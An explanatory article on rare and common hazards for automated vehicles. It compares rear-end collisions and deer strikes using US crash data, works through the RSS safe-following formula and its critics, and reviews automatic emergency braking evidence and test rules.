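# Common and rare hazards in autonomous driving: rear-end collisions, deer on the road and the long tail

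## How often do rear-end collisions and deer strikes happen?

An automated vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates without a human at the controls for some or all of a trip. The controller is the system that turns sensor data into these movements. Engineers may program it by hand, train it on recorded driving, or combine both methods. Every controller has to cope with hazards, which are conditions on the road that can lead to harm if the vehicle responds wrongly or too late. Some hazards, such as a car braking ahead, occur many times on a single drive, while a great many others each occur only once in years of driving. A deer stepping onto the road is less common than a car braking ahead, but how much less depends heavily on where and when the vehicle drives.

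Engineers call such situations scenarios. A scenario is a stretch of driving, with its road, conditions and road users, in which a hazard may appear. For example, an automated vehicle may be travelling at 65 miles per hour on a dry highway in daytime traffic, two seconds behind another car, when the car ahead brakes. The controller first detects the change using cameras, which pick up the brake lights, and radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), which registers a shrinking gap. It then predicts how hard the other car will slow and whether it will stop, plans a response, usually to brake in its lane, and sends commands to the brakes. At 65 miles per hour the vehicle covers about 95 feet each second, so the two-second gap is about 190 feet. If both vehicles can brake equally hard, the one behind needs that gap only for the distance it travels before it starts braking.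 Half a second of detecting and planning uses about 48 feet.

Suppose the same vehicle is traveling at the same speed on a two-lane country road at dusk when a deer walks out of the trees 250 feet ahead. The four steps are the same, but each of the first three is harder. The deer has no lights, and grass may hide half of it. It may stand still, bolt across or turn back, and a second may follow, because deer seldom travel alone, according to the Wisconsin transport department's fact sheet *Deer Crashes in Wisconsin*. The vehicle has to choose between braking in its lane and steering around the deer. The department advises human drivers to brake firmly and stay in lane, because a vehicle that swerves suddenly can hit a tree or another vehicle. Unlike a braking car, the deer doesn't keep moving forward as the vehicle slows, so the vehicle needs its whole stopping distance. That is around 200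 feet of hard braking on dry pavement, plus 95 feet for every second of delay. A distance of 250 feet therefore gives the vehicle about half a second to detect, predict and plan.

Three terms separate the ways in which these hazards differ. Exposure is how often a vehicle meets a given hazard, per mile, per hour or per drive. Severity is how much harm results when the hazard ends in a crash. Risk is the expected harm, which combines them:

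risk = exposure × chance of a crash at each encounter × severity

Police statistics count crashes, so they reflect the product of the first two factors, not exposure alone. A commuter in heavy traffic may follow a braking car dozens of times a day, nearly always without crashing, but see a deer on the road twice a year. Two hazards can therefore have similar crash counts even though drivers meet one of them thousands of times more often than the other.

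An automated vehicle also won't necessarily encounter every hazard. Its operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which its makers intend it to drive. A driverless taxi might serve only the centre of one city, and a driverless truck might run on a single rural highway at night. The choice of domain affects how often the vehicle encounters each hazard, even if the controller stays the same.

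### Crash counts and death counts give different rankings

The main US figures come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which counts every fatal crash and estimates the rest from a national sample of police reports. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* estimates that there were 6,138,359 police-reported crashes that year, over about 3.25 trillion vehicle miles. The 2023 figures remain the firmest base for comparing types of crash, because the online edition of *Traffic Safety Facts* lists the 2023 fatality data as final and the 2024 file as still open to change. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives 6.18 million crashes for 2024, a rise too small to be statistically significant.

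The table compares the 2023 counts of rear-end collisions and deer strikes with those of three less frequent types of crash. Dividing NHTSA's counts gives the miles per crash and the share of crashes that were fatal.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Share of all crashes | Vehicle miles per crash | Injury crashes | Fatal crashes | Fatal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 1,748,481 | 28.5% | 1.9 million | 461,282 | 2,701 | 0.15% |
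| Live animal | 337,647 | 5.5% | 9.6 million | 40,950 | 218 | 0.06% |
| Head-on | 174,842 | 2.8% | 18.6 million | 87,363 | 4,230 | 2.4% |
| Pedestrian | 69,041 | 1.1% | 47 million | 60,848 | 6,777 | 9.8% |
| Train | 1,080 | 0.02% | 3.0 billion | 133 | 110 | 10.2% |

Deer strikes are much more common than discussions of rare events usually suggest. Nationally, rear-end collisions are only about five times as frequent as crashes with live animals. That figure covers every species, so deer strikes alone are somewhat rarer. The best available breakdown by species is in *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. It cites a review of 147 fatal animal crashes in nine states between 2000 and 2002, in which 77% of the struck animals were deer and the rest included cattle, horses, dogs and bears. If deer also make up about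 three quarters of all animal crashes, rear-end collisions are about seven times as frequent as deer strikes.

Which of these hazards matters most depends on whether one counts crashes, deaths or injuries. Roughly one rear-end crash in 650 is fatal, compared with one animal crash in 1,550 and one pedestrian crash in ten. Pedestrian crashes are 25 times rarer than rear-end crashes but account for two and a half times as many fatal crashes. American drivers cover about 480 million miles for each fatal pedestrian crash, 1.2 billion for each fatal rear-end crash and nearly 15 billion for each fatal animal crash, and these distances affect how much testing each type requires. Rear-end crashes cause by far the most injuries, followed by pedestrian crashes and then animal crashes.

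Shares of crashes and deaths also differed in 2024. According to the National Safety Council's *Type of Crash*, collisions between motor vehicles made up 71% of crashes and 43% of deaths. Crashes with fixed objects or pedestrians, and non-collisions such as rollovers, together accounted for 53% of deaths but a quarter or less of crashes.

NHTSA classifies crashes by their first harmful event, the first thing in the sequence that causes damage or injury. NHTSA (2025) applies labels such as "rear end" only when that event was a collision between two vehicles in traffic. If a driver swerves around a deer and hits a tree, the crash is therefore counted in the tree row, which held 94,391 crashes in 2023, 2,535 of them fatal. If a driver brakes for a deer and is hit from behind, the crash is counted in the rear-end row. The live-animal row includes only crashes in which the vehicle hit the animal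 first, so its 218 fatal crashes are a lower bound on the deaths in which animals played a part.

Fatal collisions with animals often involve a second, more harmful event, such as a rollover. According to IIHS, 210 people died in animal collisions in 2024. Of these, 133 died in crashes where the animal was the most harmful thing struck. Another 26 died in crashes where a rollover did the most damage, 16 where another vehicle did, and 16 where a fixed object did.

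Severity also depends on the type of vehicle that hits the deer. Wisconsin had 223 crashes between motorcycles and deer in 2025, and Wisconsin DOT estimates that about 38% of such crashes end in death or serious injury, compared with around 0.1% for passenger vehicles. In Michigan in 2024, motorcycles were half a percent of the vehicles in deer crashes, but motorcyclists were seven of the fourteen people killed, according to Michigan Traffic Crash Facts' *Michigan Motor Vehicle-Deer Involved Crashes*. The national fatal share of 0.06% therefore probably overstates the danger to people inside an automated car or truck, at least when the vehicle stays on the road.

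### Road, season and hour

National averages hide most of the variation between states. In Michigan, deer strikes, the supposedly rare hazard, are nearly as common as rear-end collisions. Police there recorded 58,324 crashes involving deer in 2024, while the Michigan State Police's *2024 Statewide Traffic Crash Data Year End Report* gives 62,704 rear-end crashes, or about 66,000 including those in which a vehicle was turning. Deer were involved in a fifth of the state's 288,880 crashes that year. The 2025 figures were similar. The radio station WGRD reports 58,271 deer crashes, and Michigan State Police's *Final 2025 crash data shows roadway deaths decreased but challenges remain* (2026) puts the total number of crashes at 290,221.

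The share of crashes involving deer varies even more within a state. In Alcona County, on Lake Huron, deer were involved in 409 of 539 crashes in 2024, about 76%. In Missaukee County they were involved in 434 of 660, or 66%. Michigan Traffic Crash Facts' *2024 Rural Area* counts all of Missaukee's crashes as rural, compared with 6.7% of those in Oakland County, on the edge of Detroit. In Oakland, deer were involved in 2,024 of 35,951 crashes, under 6%. Oakland's drivers still hit nearly five times as many deer as Missaukee's did, because there are so many more drivers. A suburb can have thousands of deer strikes a year even if the chance of one on any single trip is low, which matters to a company planning a large fleet there.

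Texas publishes the clearest split between rural and urban crashes. The state transport department's *First Harmful Event of Crashes and Injuries by Severity 2024* lists an animal as the first thing struck in 5,565 of 151,432 rural crashes (one in 27) and 1,014 of 402,714 urban crashes (about one in 400). Seventeen of the 18 fatal animal crashes happened on rural roads.

These are shares of crashes, not rates per mile. Cities have more crashes of other kinds, which by itself lowers the animal share there. But rural areas also had more than five times as many animal crashes as cities by raw count, even though cities had well over twice as many crashes in total. A robotaxi that stays in urban Texas and a truck that drives between Texas cities face different mixes of hazards, and the safety record of one is weak evidence about the other.

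The share of crashes that involve deer depends as much on the time of day as on the road. The following are Michigan's shares for each part of the day in 2024.

| Time of day | Deer crashes | All crashes | Deer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 3 a.m. | 3,660 | 12,878 | 28% |
| 3 to 6 a.m. | 5,903 | 13,178 | 45% |
| 6 to 9 a.m. | 14,274 | 43,570 | 33% |
| 9 a.m. to noon | 3,166 | 35,124 | 9% |
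| Noon to 3 p.m. | 2,446 | 46,804 | 5% |
| 3 to 6 p.m. | 5,122 | 65,506 | 8% |
| 6 to 9 p.m. | 13,974 | 45,308 | 31% |
| 9 p.m. to midnight | 9,776 | 26,254 | 37% |

Deer are involved in nearly half of all reported crashes in the state before dawn, compared with one in twenty in the early afternoon. Of the deer crashes, 53% happened in the dark on unlit roads. An operator could sharply reduce its exposure to deer by keeping its vehicles off the road from dusk to mid-morning, but a freight company that bought driverless trucks to run them overnight would lose much of the benefit it paid for.

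The risk of hitting a deer also depends on the season. Deer mate in October and November, and 43% of Michigan's deer crashes in 2024 happened in the last quarter of the year. Deer were involved in 34% of the state's crashes in November, compared with under 14% in August. Insurance claims show a similar pattern. Carrier Management (2025) reports that about 650,000 of the 1.7 million animal claims nationwide in the year to June 2025 came from October to December.

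Deaths in animal collisions peak in summer, even though deer strikes are more frequent in autumn. IIHS's quarterly figures for 2015 to 2024 add up to 1,964 deaths, with 644 in July to September, 566 in April to June, 563 in October to December and 191 in January to March. Motorcycles are a likely reason, since Wisconsin DOT links a second peak in deaths and injuries, in May and June, to higher speeds and more motorcycles on the road. Most autumn strikes only damage the car, and a larger share of summer strikes are fatal.

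### Most animal strikes never reach a police report

All of these counts depend on someone calling the police. A driver who hits a deer has no other driver to exchange details with and, if the car still runs, little reason to wait at the roadside. Reporting rules also leave out the mildest crashes. In Michigan, police file a crash report only if there is a death, an injury or at least $1,000 of damage.

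Comparing insurance and police figures suggests that police hear of fewer than one in five of the animal collisions for which drivers file claims. State Farm, the largest US insurer of private cars, estimates each year how many animal claims drivers file across the whole industry. Its estimate was over 1.8 million for both the year to June 2023 (CollisionWeek, *State Farm Reports 1.8 Million Animal Collisions in 12 Months*, 2023) and the year to June 2024 (CollisionWeek, *State Farm Data Shows Odds of Hitting an Animal Down Slightly*, 2024). Together the two periods cover calendar 2023, for which NHTSA estimated 337,647 police-reported animal crashes.

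Differences in what the two sources count could explain part of the gap. Almost none of it comes from counting claims by vehicle and police reports by crash, since Michigan's 58,324 deer crashes involved only 58,567 vehicles. The species included matter more. Rodents rank second to deer in the latest ranking in State Farm's *How likely are you to have an animal collision?*. Few drivers are likely to claim for hitting a rodent, so damage to parked cars, such as chewed wiring, probably makes up much of that category. Deer alone, which are a fairer comparison, accounted for nearly 1.3 million claims in the year to June 2024, still almost four times NHTSA's count for all animals.

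The insurers' figure also misses some strikes, because damage from an animal usually falls under comprehensive cover, which is optional in most states. Many drivers trimmed or dropped this cover when premiums for full coverage rose 46% between 2022 and 2024, according to Insurance Business' *Animal strikes make up most comprehensive losses in these states*. State Farm (2025) put animal claims at 1.7 million for the year to June 2025, over 1.1 million of them for deer. Its latest estimate, for the year to June 2026, is over 1.6 million. Drivers may be hitting fewer animals, or fewer drivers may have a policy that covers the damage.

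The count of 1.75 million rear-end collisions is also too low, because drivers settle small bumps in traffic without the police. These sources do not give the size of that undercount, so the claims do not show that animal strikes outnumber rear-end collisions. They do show that "five times less frequent" describes police reports. If police miss a larger share of deer strikes than of rear-end crashes, which seems likely when only one party is there to call them, the true ratio is smaller.

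Under-reporting also makes strikes look more severe than they are, because police learn of nearly every death but few dented fenders. Dividing NHTSA's 218 fatal crashes by 1.3 million deer claims lowers the fatal share from 0.06% to under 0.02%. The injury share is 12% in the police data but 5% in a study described by the Michigan news site Gander Newsroom, out of an estimated one to two million crashes with large animals a year.

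Comparing states shows the same effect. About 0.27% of the animal crashes in the Texas records for 2024 were fatal, roughly eleven times the 0.024% for Michigan's deer crashes. Faster roads and heavier animals, such as cattle, may explain some of the difference. A simpler explanation for much of the rest is that minor strikes seldom enter the Texas records. Texas counted 6,579 animal crashes to Michigan's 58,324, yet over the past ten years it had more deaths from animal collisions than any other state. Comparisons within one state are more reliable because the same police forces and rules apply throughout.

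### The long tail

Rear-end collisions and deer strikes are both frequent hazards. Collisions with trains are much rarer, with police recording about one every three billion vehicle miles, some 1,600 times less often than a rear-end crash. Other hazards are so unusual that NHTSA's table of crash types has no separate row for them. For example, it includes any crash involving a person lying in the road among the 69,041 involving pedestrians. If one in a hundred of those involved someone lying down, a figure chosen only for illustration, the country would have one for every 4.7 billion miles driven. Few hazards have worse consequences, because the person cannot move out of the way and even an ordinary pedestrian crash is fatal one time in ten.

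Engineers call this part of the distribution the long tail, or sometimes the heavy tail: the many hazards that are each rare but together carry considerable risk. Whether the tail matters depends on a race between two quantities. Further down the list each hazard is rarer, but there are more hazards of that rarity. A power law is the simplest way to describe the race. Rank the hazards from most to least frequent and suppose that the hazard at rank *k* occurs at a rate of

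rate(*k*) = rate(1) / *k*ᵃ

where the exponent *a* sets how steeply the curve falls. With *a* = 1, the tenth hazard on the list is a tenth as frequent as the first and the thousandth is a thousandth as frequent. With *a* = 2, the tenth is already a hundred times rarer than the first. The table applies both exponents to an imaginary list of 10,000 hazards and gives each band's share of all encounters.

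| Rank of hazard | Number of hazards | Share of encounters, *a* = 1 | Share of encounters, *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.2% | 60.8% |
| 2 to 10 | 9 | 19.7% | 33.4% |
| 11 to 100 | 90 | 23.1% | 5.2% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 900 | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 23.5% | under 0.1% |

On the gentler curve, hazards outside the top hundred make up 47% of all encounters, though each is less than a hundredth as frequent as the most common hazard. A controller that handled the ten most common hazards perfectly would cover only 30% of encounters on this curve, but 94% on the steeper one, where its makers could nearly ignore the rest. Knowing that the distribution has a long tail is therefore not enough to tell how much rare hazards matter. The steepness has to be estimated from data, which are scarcest where the two curves differ most.

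The list also depends partly on how hazards are described. "Live animal" is one hazard or a dozen, depending on whether a deer, a loose horse and a dog on a leash need different responses from the controller. Finer divisions lengthen the tail without changing the hazards themselves. The table counts encounters, not harm, so if rare hazards tend to be more severe, as the pedestrian and train figures may indicate, the tail carries a larger share of the risk than of the encounters. Deer strikes are an exception, since they are both rarer and milder than rear-end collisions.

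Crash records give some evidence that the tail on real roads is not negligible. NHTSA's 2023 table has four rows marked "Other/Unknown", one each for collisions between vehicles, collisions with fixed objects, collisions with objects that are not fixed, and crashes without a collision. Together they contain 419,488 crashes, more than the live-animal row, and 2,978 fatal crashes, more than the rear-end row. In IIHS's list of fixed objects struck in fatal crashes in 2024, trees account for 3,456 deaths and utility poles, the next named object, for 910. The "other" category accounts for 942. Some of these entries reflect missing information rather than unusual events, so they cannot determine the exponent. But a designer who considered only the named categories would leave out several thousand deaths a year.

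A fleet can meet rare hazards often and still go a year without meeting most kinds of rare hazard. Suppose there are 1,000 hazards, each of which a vehicle meets on average once in 100 million miles, and a company runs 1,000 vehicles for 50,000 miles a year each. The fleet covers 50 million miles a year and should expect about 500 encounters with these hazards, more than one a day. But if encounters are independent, the fleet has about a 60% chance of not meeting any particular hazard that year, so the company would have no record of most of them. The list also leaves out hazards that nobody has thought of yet.

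## Which safety rules cover both a braking car and a deer?

No company can write a separate instruction for every hazard, so controllers also need shared safety rules, which are limits on behaviour that apply on every trip and in every manoeuvre. The most general rule for speed, which American lawyers call "assured clear distance ahead", is to be able to stop within the distance you can see is clear. It covers a stalled truck, a fallen tree and a deer standing in the lane, because it depends only on how far away the obstacle is.

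Under this rule, the vehicle's stopping distance must be shorter than the clear road ahead. The distance covered before braking starts grows in proportion to speed, but the braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a vehicle going twice as fast needs four times the distance to brake.

The rule of leaving a full stopping distance is too strict when following a moving car. Drivers on a busy highway rarely leave that much space, and they don't need to, because the car ahead keeps moving forward while it brakes.

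### The following-distance formula

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, expressed this reasoning mathematically. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalises the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others, as five rules. A vehicle should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It should be careful where it can't see far, and it should avoid any crash that it can avoid without causing another. The rules limit what any controller may do, including one trained on recordings of careful drivers.

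The rule against hitting anyone from behind has an exact formula. The smallest safe gap between the front of one vehicle and the rear of the vehicle ahead is

gap = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the rear vehicle and *u* is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The response time *ρ* (rho) is how long the rear vehicle takes to start braking. During that time, the rear vehicle may accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the vehicle ahead brakes at a rate of at most *B*. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe gap is zero.

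Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph). The rear vehicle takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and can then brake at 6 m/s² or more. The vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

| Part of the formula | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| *vρ* | Road covered during the response time at the original speed | 12.5 m |
| ½*aρ*² | Extra road covered if the vehicle is speeding up | 0.25 m |
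| (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* | Road covered while braking to a stop | 56.3 m |
| −*u*² / 2*B* | Road the car ahead covers while braking to a stop | −39.1 m |
| Safe gap | | 30.0 m |

A gap of 30 metres takes 1.2 seconds to cover at that speed. This is shorter than the usual two-second advice mainly because the response is quick. With a response time of 1.5 seconds, which is closer to a human driver's, the formula gives 66 metres.

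Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a vehicle following this rule never hits the car ahead, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *B*. When the gap becomes too short, the rear vehicle must brake at *b* or more after its response time, until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. In the worst case the car ahead brakes harder, so after the two speeds match, it is the slower car and the gap shrinks until both stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula keeps it from falling below zero at the end. Every such episode starts from a safe gap and finishes with a safe gap or a standstill, so by induction the argument covers the whole drive.

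The stop-within-sight rule is a special case of the following-distance formula. For a deer standing in the lane, *u* is zero, so the last part of the formula disappears and the vehicle needs about 69 metres (227 feet) of clear road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same connection using *B*. If *B* were infinite, the car ahead could stop instantly, so a follower would have to treat every car as if it were already standing still.

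The formula also gives a safe speed for any sight distance. If a bend or the range of the headlights keeps the deer out of sight until it is 50 metres away, the vehicle can safely travel at no more than about 20.7 m/s (46 mph). On the same assumptions, the vehicle in the earlier country-road example, with a deer 250 feet ahead, should have been going 59 mph instead of 65.

A vehicle often has to respond to several road users at once, so it calculates a separate acceleration limit for each and obeys the strictest. If a car is braking 40 metres ahead and a deer is standing on the road beyond it, for example, the vehicle follows whichever limit requires harder braking.

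That works only if the vehicle can see both. Suppose it follows a car at the safe gap of 30 metres, and the car swerves around a deer at the last moment. The deer is then about 35 metres away, allowing for the length of the car, and the vehicle needs 69 metres to stop. If the vehicle can't swerve too, it will hit the deer at about 16 m/s (36 mph), even with a half-second response and braking of 8 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss this case with a stopped car in place of the deer, and let the follower assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it, because normal highway driving would otherwise be impossible. The assumption is reasonable for a queue of cars, but a deer can step out in front of a driver who has done nothing wrong.

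### When the deer enters too late

The formula protects a vehicle from a deer that is already in its lane when it comes into view at a sufficient distance. It can't help when a deer enters the lane closer than that. Suppose one steps out 20 metres ahead, and the vehicle responds after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². (The 6 m/s² in the formula is the braking it can guarantee, and on dry pavement it may do better.)

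| Speed before braking | Covered before braking | Left for braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s (67 mph) | 15 m | 5 m | 28.6 m/s |
| 25 m/s (56 mph) | 12.5 m | 7.5 m | 22.5 m/s |
| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 10 m | 10 m | 15.5 m/s |
| 15 m/s (34 mph) | 7.5 m | 12.5 m | 5.0 m/s |
| 14.3 m/s (32 mph) | 7.2 m | 12.8 m | no impact |

Slowing from 25 to 15 m/s before a deer appears cuts the impact speed by more than three quarters and the impact energy by about 95%. A faster controller would help much less. A vehicle travelling at 25 m/s would still hit the deer at 17.5 m/s even if it braked the instant the deer appeared.

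The vehicle therefore has to slow down before a deer is in the lane, which it can't do everywhere. Slowing from 25 m/s to 15 m/s lengthens a ten-mile trip from about 11 minutes to 18. Michigan's crash records suggest that slowing down would help most in deer country before dawn, but they don't show how low the speed should be, which depends on how often and how suddenly deer enter the road.

Whether a vehicle has to slow for a deer beside the road can depend on how its makers assume the deer will move. A vehicle travelling at 25 m/s needs about 4.8 seconds to stop on the formula's assumptions. If a deer could set off towards the lane at 5 m/s, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would cover 24 metres in that time. The vehicle would have to start slowing for every deer it saw within 24 metres of the lane. If its makers assumed instead that a grazing deer stays where it is, the vehicle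 wouldn't slow down.

### What counts as foreseeable

RSS deals with this kind of uncertainty by defining some behaviour as unreasonable, such as braking harder than *B*, and allowing a vehicle to assume that it won't happen. Choosing *B* involves a trade-off between safety and traffic flow. In the worked example, raising *B* from 8 to 10 m/s² increases the safe gap from 30 to 38 metres, while lowering it to 6 m/s² reduces the gap to 17 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set such values, because these values determine what every driver, human or automated, may expect of the others.

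For pedestrians, the assumptions depend on the road. Someone standing on a residential street might set off in any direction, so the model allows for half a second of acceleration at 2 m/s², followed by braking at the same rate. The person would travel 50 centimetres, so vehicles must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius. On a faster road with a sidewalk, the model assumes that people on the sidewalk will stay there. If someone steps out anyway, the vehicle has to brake if there is enough room to stop, but it isn't responsible for the crash if there isn't.

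These assumptions make sense for people, who understand traffic and want to stay out of its way. There is no similar reason to expect a startled deer to stop after half a second, or to stay on the roadside because the vehicle has priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend their pedestrian rules to "other road users" but give no values for animals.

Hidden areas raise the same problem. If a vehicle had to assume that a car might be approaching out of sight at an enormous speed, it could never pull out of a junction beside a building. RSS therefore sets a maximum speed that the vehicle should assume for hidden road users, and the vehicle only has to drive slowly enough to cope with someone moving at that speed. It may also assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car won't jump into its path. Once anyone comes into view, the ordinary rules apply.

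Treating a deer hidden in long grass the same way would let the vehicle pass at full speed. If the deer then stepped out 20 metres ahead, the crash at 22.5 m/s would be nobody's fault. That may be a fair way to assign blame between two drivers, but it does little to protect the people in the vehicle. The strongest theorem in the paper, that no collisions can occur if all road users follow the rules, doesn't protect them either, because a deer can't be expected to follow the rules.

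The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, has since tried to standardise such assumptions. Its standard IEEE 2846-2022 defines a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. Developers have to consider them when they build an automated driving system's safety models, whether or not they use RSS. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of people who might leap sideways into the road at any moment. A developer could plan for that everywhere, or decide from experience when it is foreseeable.

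The working group published the standard with a review of research on how road users move (IEEE, 2022). A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, covers how to choose values for a particular scenario, update them as the scenario unfolds and check them against the model's output (IEEE, 2024). Updating would matter for a deer, because a grazing deer that starts walking towards the road requires a different assumption. IEEE also lists a 2025 amendment, which the working group drafted to add more scenarios and types of road user. The standard's published scope refers to road users and doesn't mention animals, so a developer who wants an assumption about deer will probably have to supply the evidence for it.

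Critics of RSS have questioned its numbers more than the logic of its proof. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that road conditions vary too much to assume a single worst case. On an icy hill a vehicle may need several times the stopping distance it needs on flat, dry pavement, and nobody would want a car that always drove as if on ice. If the vehicle in the worked example could brake at only 2 m/s², it would need 182 metres of clear road for the deer instead of 69. The paper also objects to picking a "worst" value that is only probably the worst, because this hides the uncertainty without removing it.

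Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection to a single worst case. Their 2017 paper allows different values for wet roads, ice and snow, and for human and automated drivers. But the vehicle still has to detect which conditions it is in. If it applies the dry-road values on a patch of ice that its sensors missed, the proof no longer holds.

Another criticism concerns delays. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) examines a simplified version of the model in which information reaches each car late. The model needs to know when the danger began in order to assign responsibility for a crash. With delays, two cars may calculate different times, and it isn't obvious that every crash has such a moment. The paper still arrives at a theorem like the original, that a car following the policy won't be responsible for a crash, but only after redefining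 responsibility to account for the delays.

*Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (2024), which calls RSS widely adopted, also reports the objection that worst-case assumptions make automated vehicles systematically underperform. It describes a proposal to adjust the safety limits to each situation, but notes that the adjustments would still depend on uncertain perception. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also worry about excessive caution. They made usefulness a goal of their model and warn that overly defensive driving would confuse other drivers and block traffic. The disagreement is mainly about how finely the assumptions should vary. For deer, there is a good case for varying them widely, because a speed that suits a Michigan back road before dawn in November would be wrong for the middle of Detroit at noon.

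### Automatic braking works best behind other cars

Many cars with human drivers already have a simpler safeguard called automatic emergency braking (AEB). It uses sensors to detect an imminent crash, then applies the brakes if the driver hasn't, or brakes harder if the driver is braking too gently. Unlike RSS, which is meant to keep a vehicle out of dangerous situations, AEB acts once a crash is close. AEB's record is the best large-scale evidence of how well automated braking works against different hazards.

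The largest recent study is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership between NHTSA and carmakers. Nine of the carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. Analysts linked these records to police crash reports from 16 states.

Vehicles with AEB tend to be newer and may travel different distances, so comparing crash counts alone would be misleading. The analysts therefore compared front-to-rear crashes with crashes that AEB can't affect, both for vehicles with AEB and for those without it. These control crashes serve as a proxy for how much each group drives. If cars without AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 200 control crashes, and cars with AEB did so 51 times, AEB would have prevented 49% of front-to-rear crashes. The analysts also adjusted for factors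 such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

| Crashes studied | Number in the sample | Reduction with automatic braking | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear, all | 582,721 | 49.1% | 48.5 to 49.7% |
| Front-to-rear, moderate or worse injury | 46,038 | 55.3% | 53.8 to 56.8% |
| Front-to-rear, fatal or serious injury | 5,744 | 41.8% | 36.2 to 46.9% |
| Pedestrians and cyclists, any injury | 17,220 | 8.5% | 3.6 to 13.2% |
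| Pedestrians and cyclists, fatal or serious injury | 5,491 | 10.0% | 1.5 to 17.8% |

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduced crashes into the car ahead by 45.5% for model years 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6% for 2021 to 2023. These figures may understate AEB's effect when it is switched on, because PARTS knew only whether a car was built with AEB, not whether it was active at the time of the crash.

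The benefit for pedestrians and cyclists is much smaller and less certain. It is also well below an earlier IIHS estimate of 25 to 27% for pedestrian crashes, although the IIHS estimate of 50% for front-to-rear crashes is close to the PARTS figure. The PARTS study has no estimate for crashes with animals because its only other category is vehicles that run off the road.

Official tests have a similar gap. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets a standard, FMVSS 127, that requires automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks. The system must react to vehicles ahead and to pedestrians, but not to deer. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that cars must avoid touching a test vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph. Cars must also brake automatically when a crash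 is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year.

The tests use a dummy vehicle that is stopped, slowing or moving slowly, and pedestrian mannequins that cross the lane, stand in it or walk along it. 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* also describes two tests for false braking, one with a steel plate on the road and one with a gap between two vehicles. None of the targets is an animal. Even if a deer counted as a pedestrian, the rule would require braking only up to 45 mph, well below the 56 mph in the worked example.

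European tests have focused on similar targets. UN Regulation No. 152, which applies to cars in Europe and elsewhere, covers vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles, and Euro NCAP's consumer tests have added motorcycles. Some carmakers have gone further. Volvo introduced braking for large animals such as moose and deer in 2016, but in Australia its engineers found that the system misjudged the distance to kangaroos, which seem farther away in mid-leap than they are. There is no field estimate for animals comparable to the one for front-to-rear crashes.

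The gap matters more in the dark. According to NHTSA, about three quarters of the injuries in rear-end crashes happen in daylight, whereas more than half of Michigan's deer crashes happen in the dark on unlit roads. FMVSS 127 includes pedestrian tests in the dark, which might lead to sensors that also detect deer better, but carmakers are struggling with these tests. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that 2025 models have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

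Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to everyone on the road, according to Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. The carmakers' trade association had already challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case was still on hold in April 2026.

### Why the numbers come from common hazards

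The stopping formula isn't specific to cars, but its values come mostly from traffic. IEEE points out that human drivers learn what to expect of others through extensive daily experience, and that automated vehicles need such expectations too. Developers can measure how hard cars brake, set *B* accordingly and then check whether the rule prevents crashes. Checking is easier when crashes are common. In the PARTS results, the estimate based on more than half a million front-to-rear crashes is accurate to within about half a percentage point, while the one based on 17,220 pedestrian and cyclist crashes could be off by nearly five points in either direction.

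Setting the numbers for rare behaviour is harder still. Suppose each of 1,000 vehicles follows a braking car 30 times a day and meets a deer on the road twice a year, like the commuter described earlier. The fleet records 30,000 braking cars a day but only 2,000 deer a year. Its operator will see about three examples a day of braking so hard that only one driver in 10,000 does it, but will wait about five years for one example of deer movement that rare.

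## Can a controller learn shared safety rules by watching careful drivers?

Engineers who write a safety rule by hand have to choose both its form and its numbers. Alternatively, they can record careful drivers and have a program infer the rule they were following from these recordings, which are called demonstrations. Researchers call this method inverse constraint learning, where "constraint" is the mathematical term for a limit on behaviour. It reverses ordinary planning, which starts with the constraint and looks for the best behaviour it permits.

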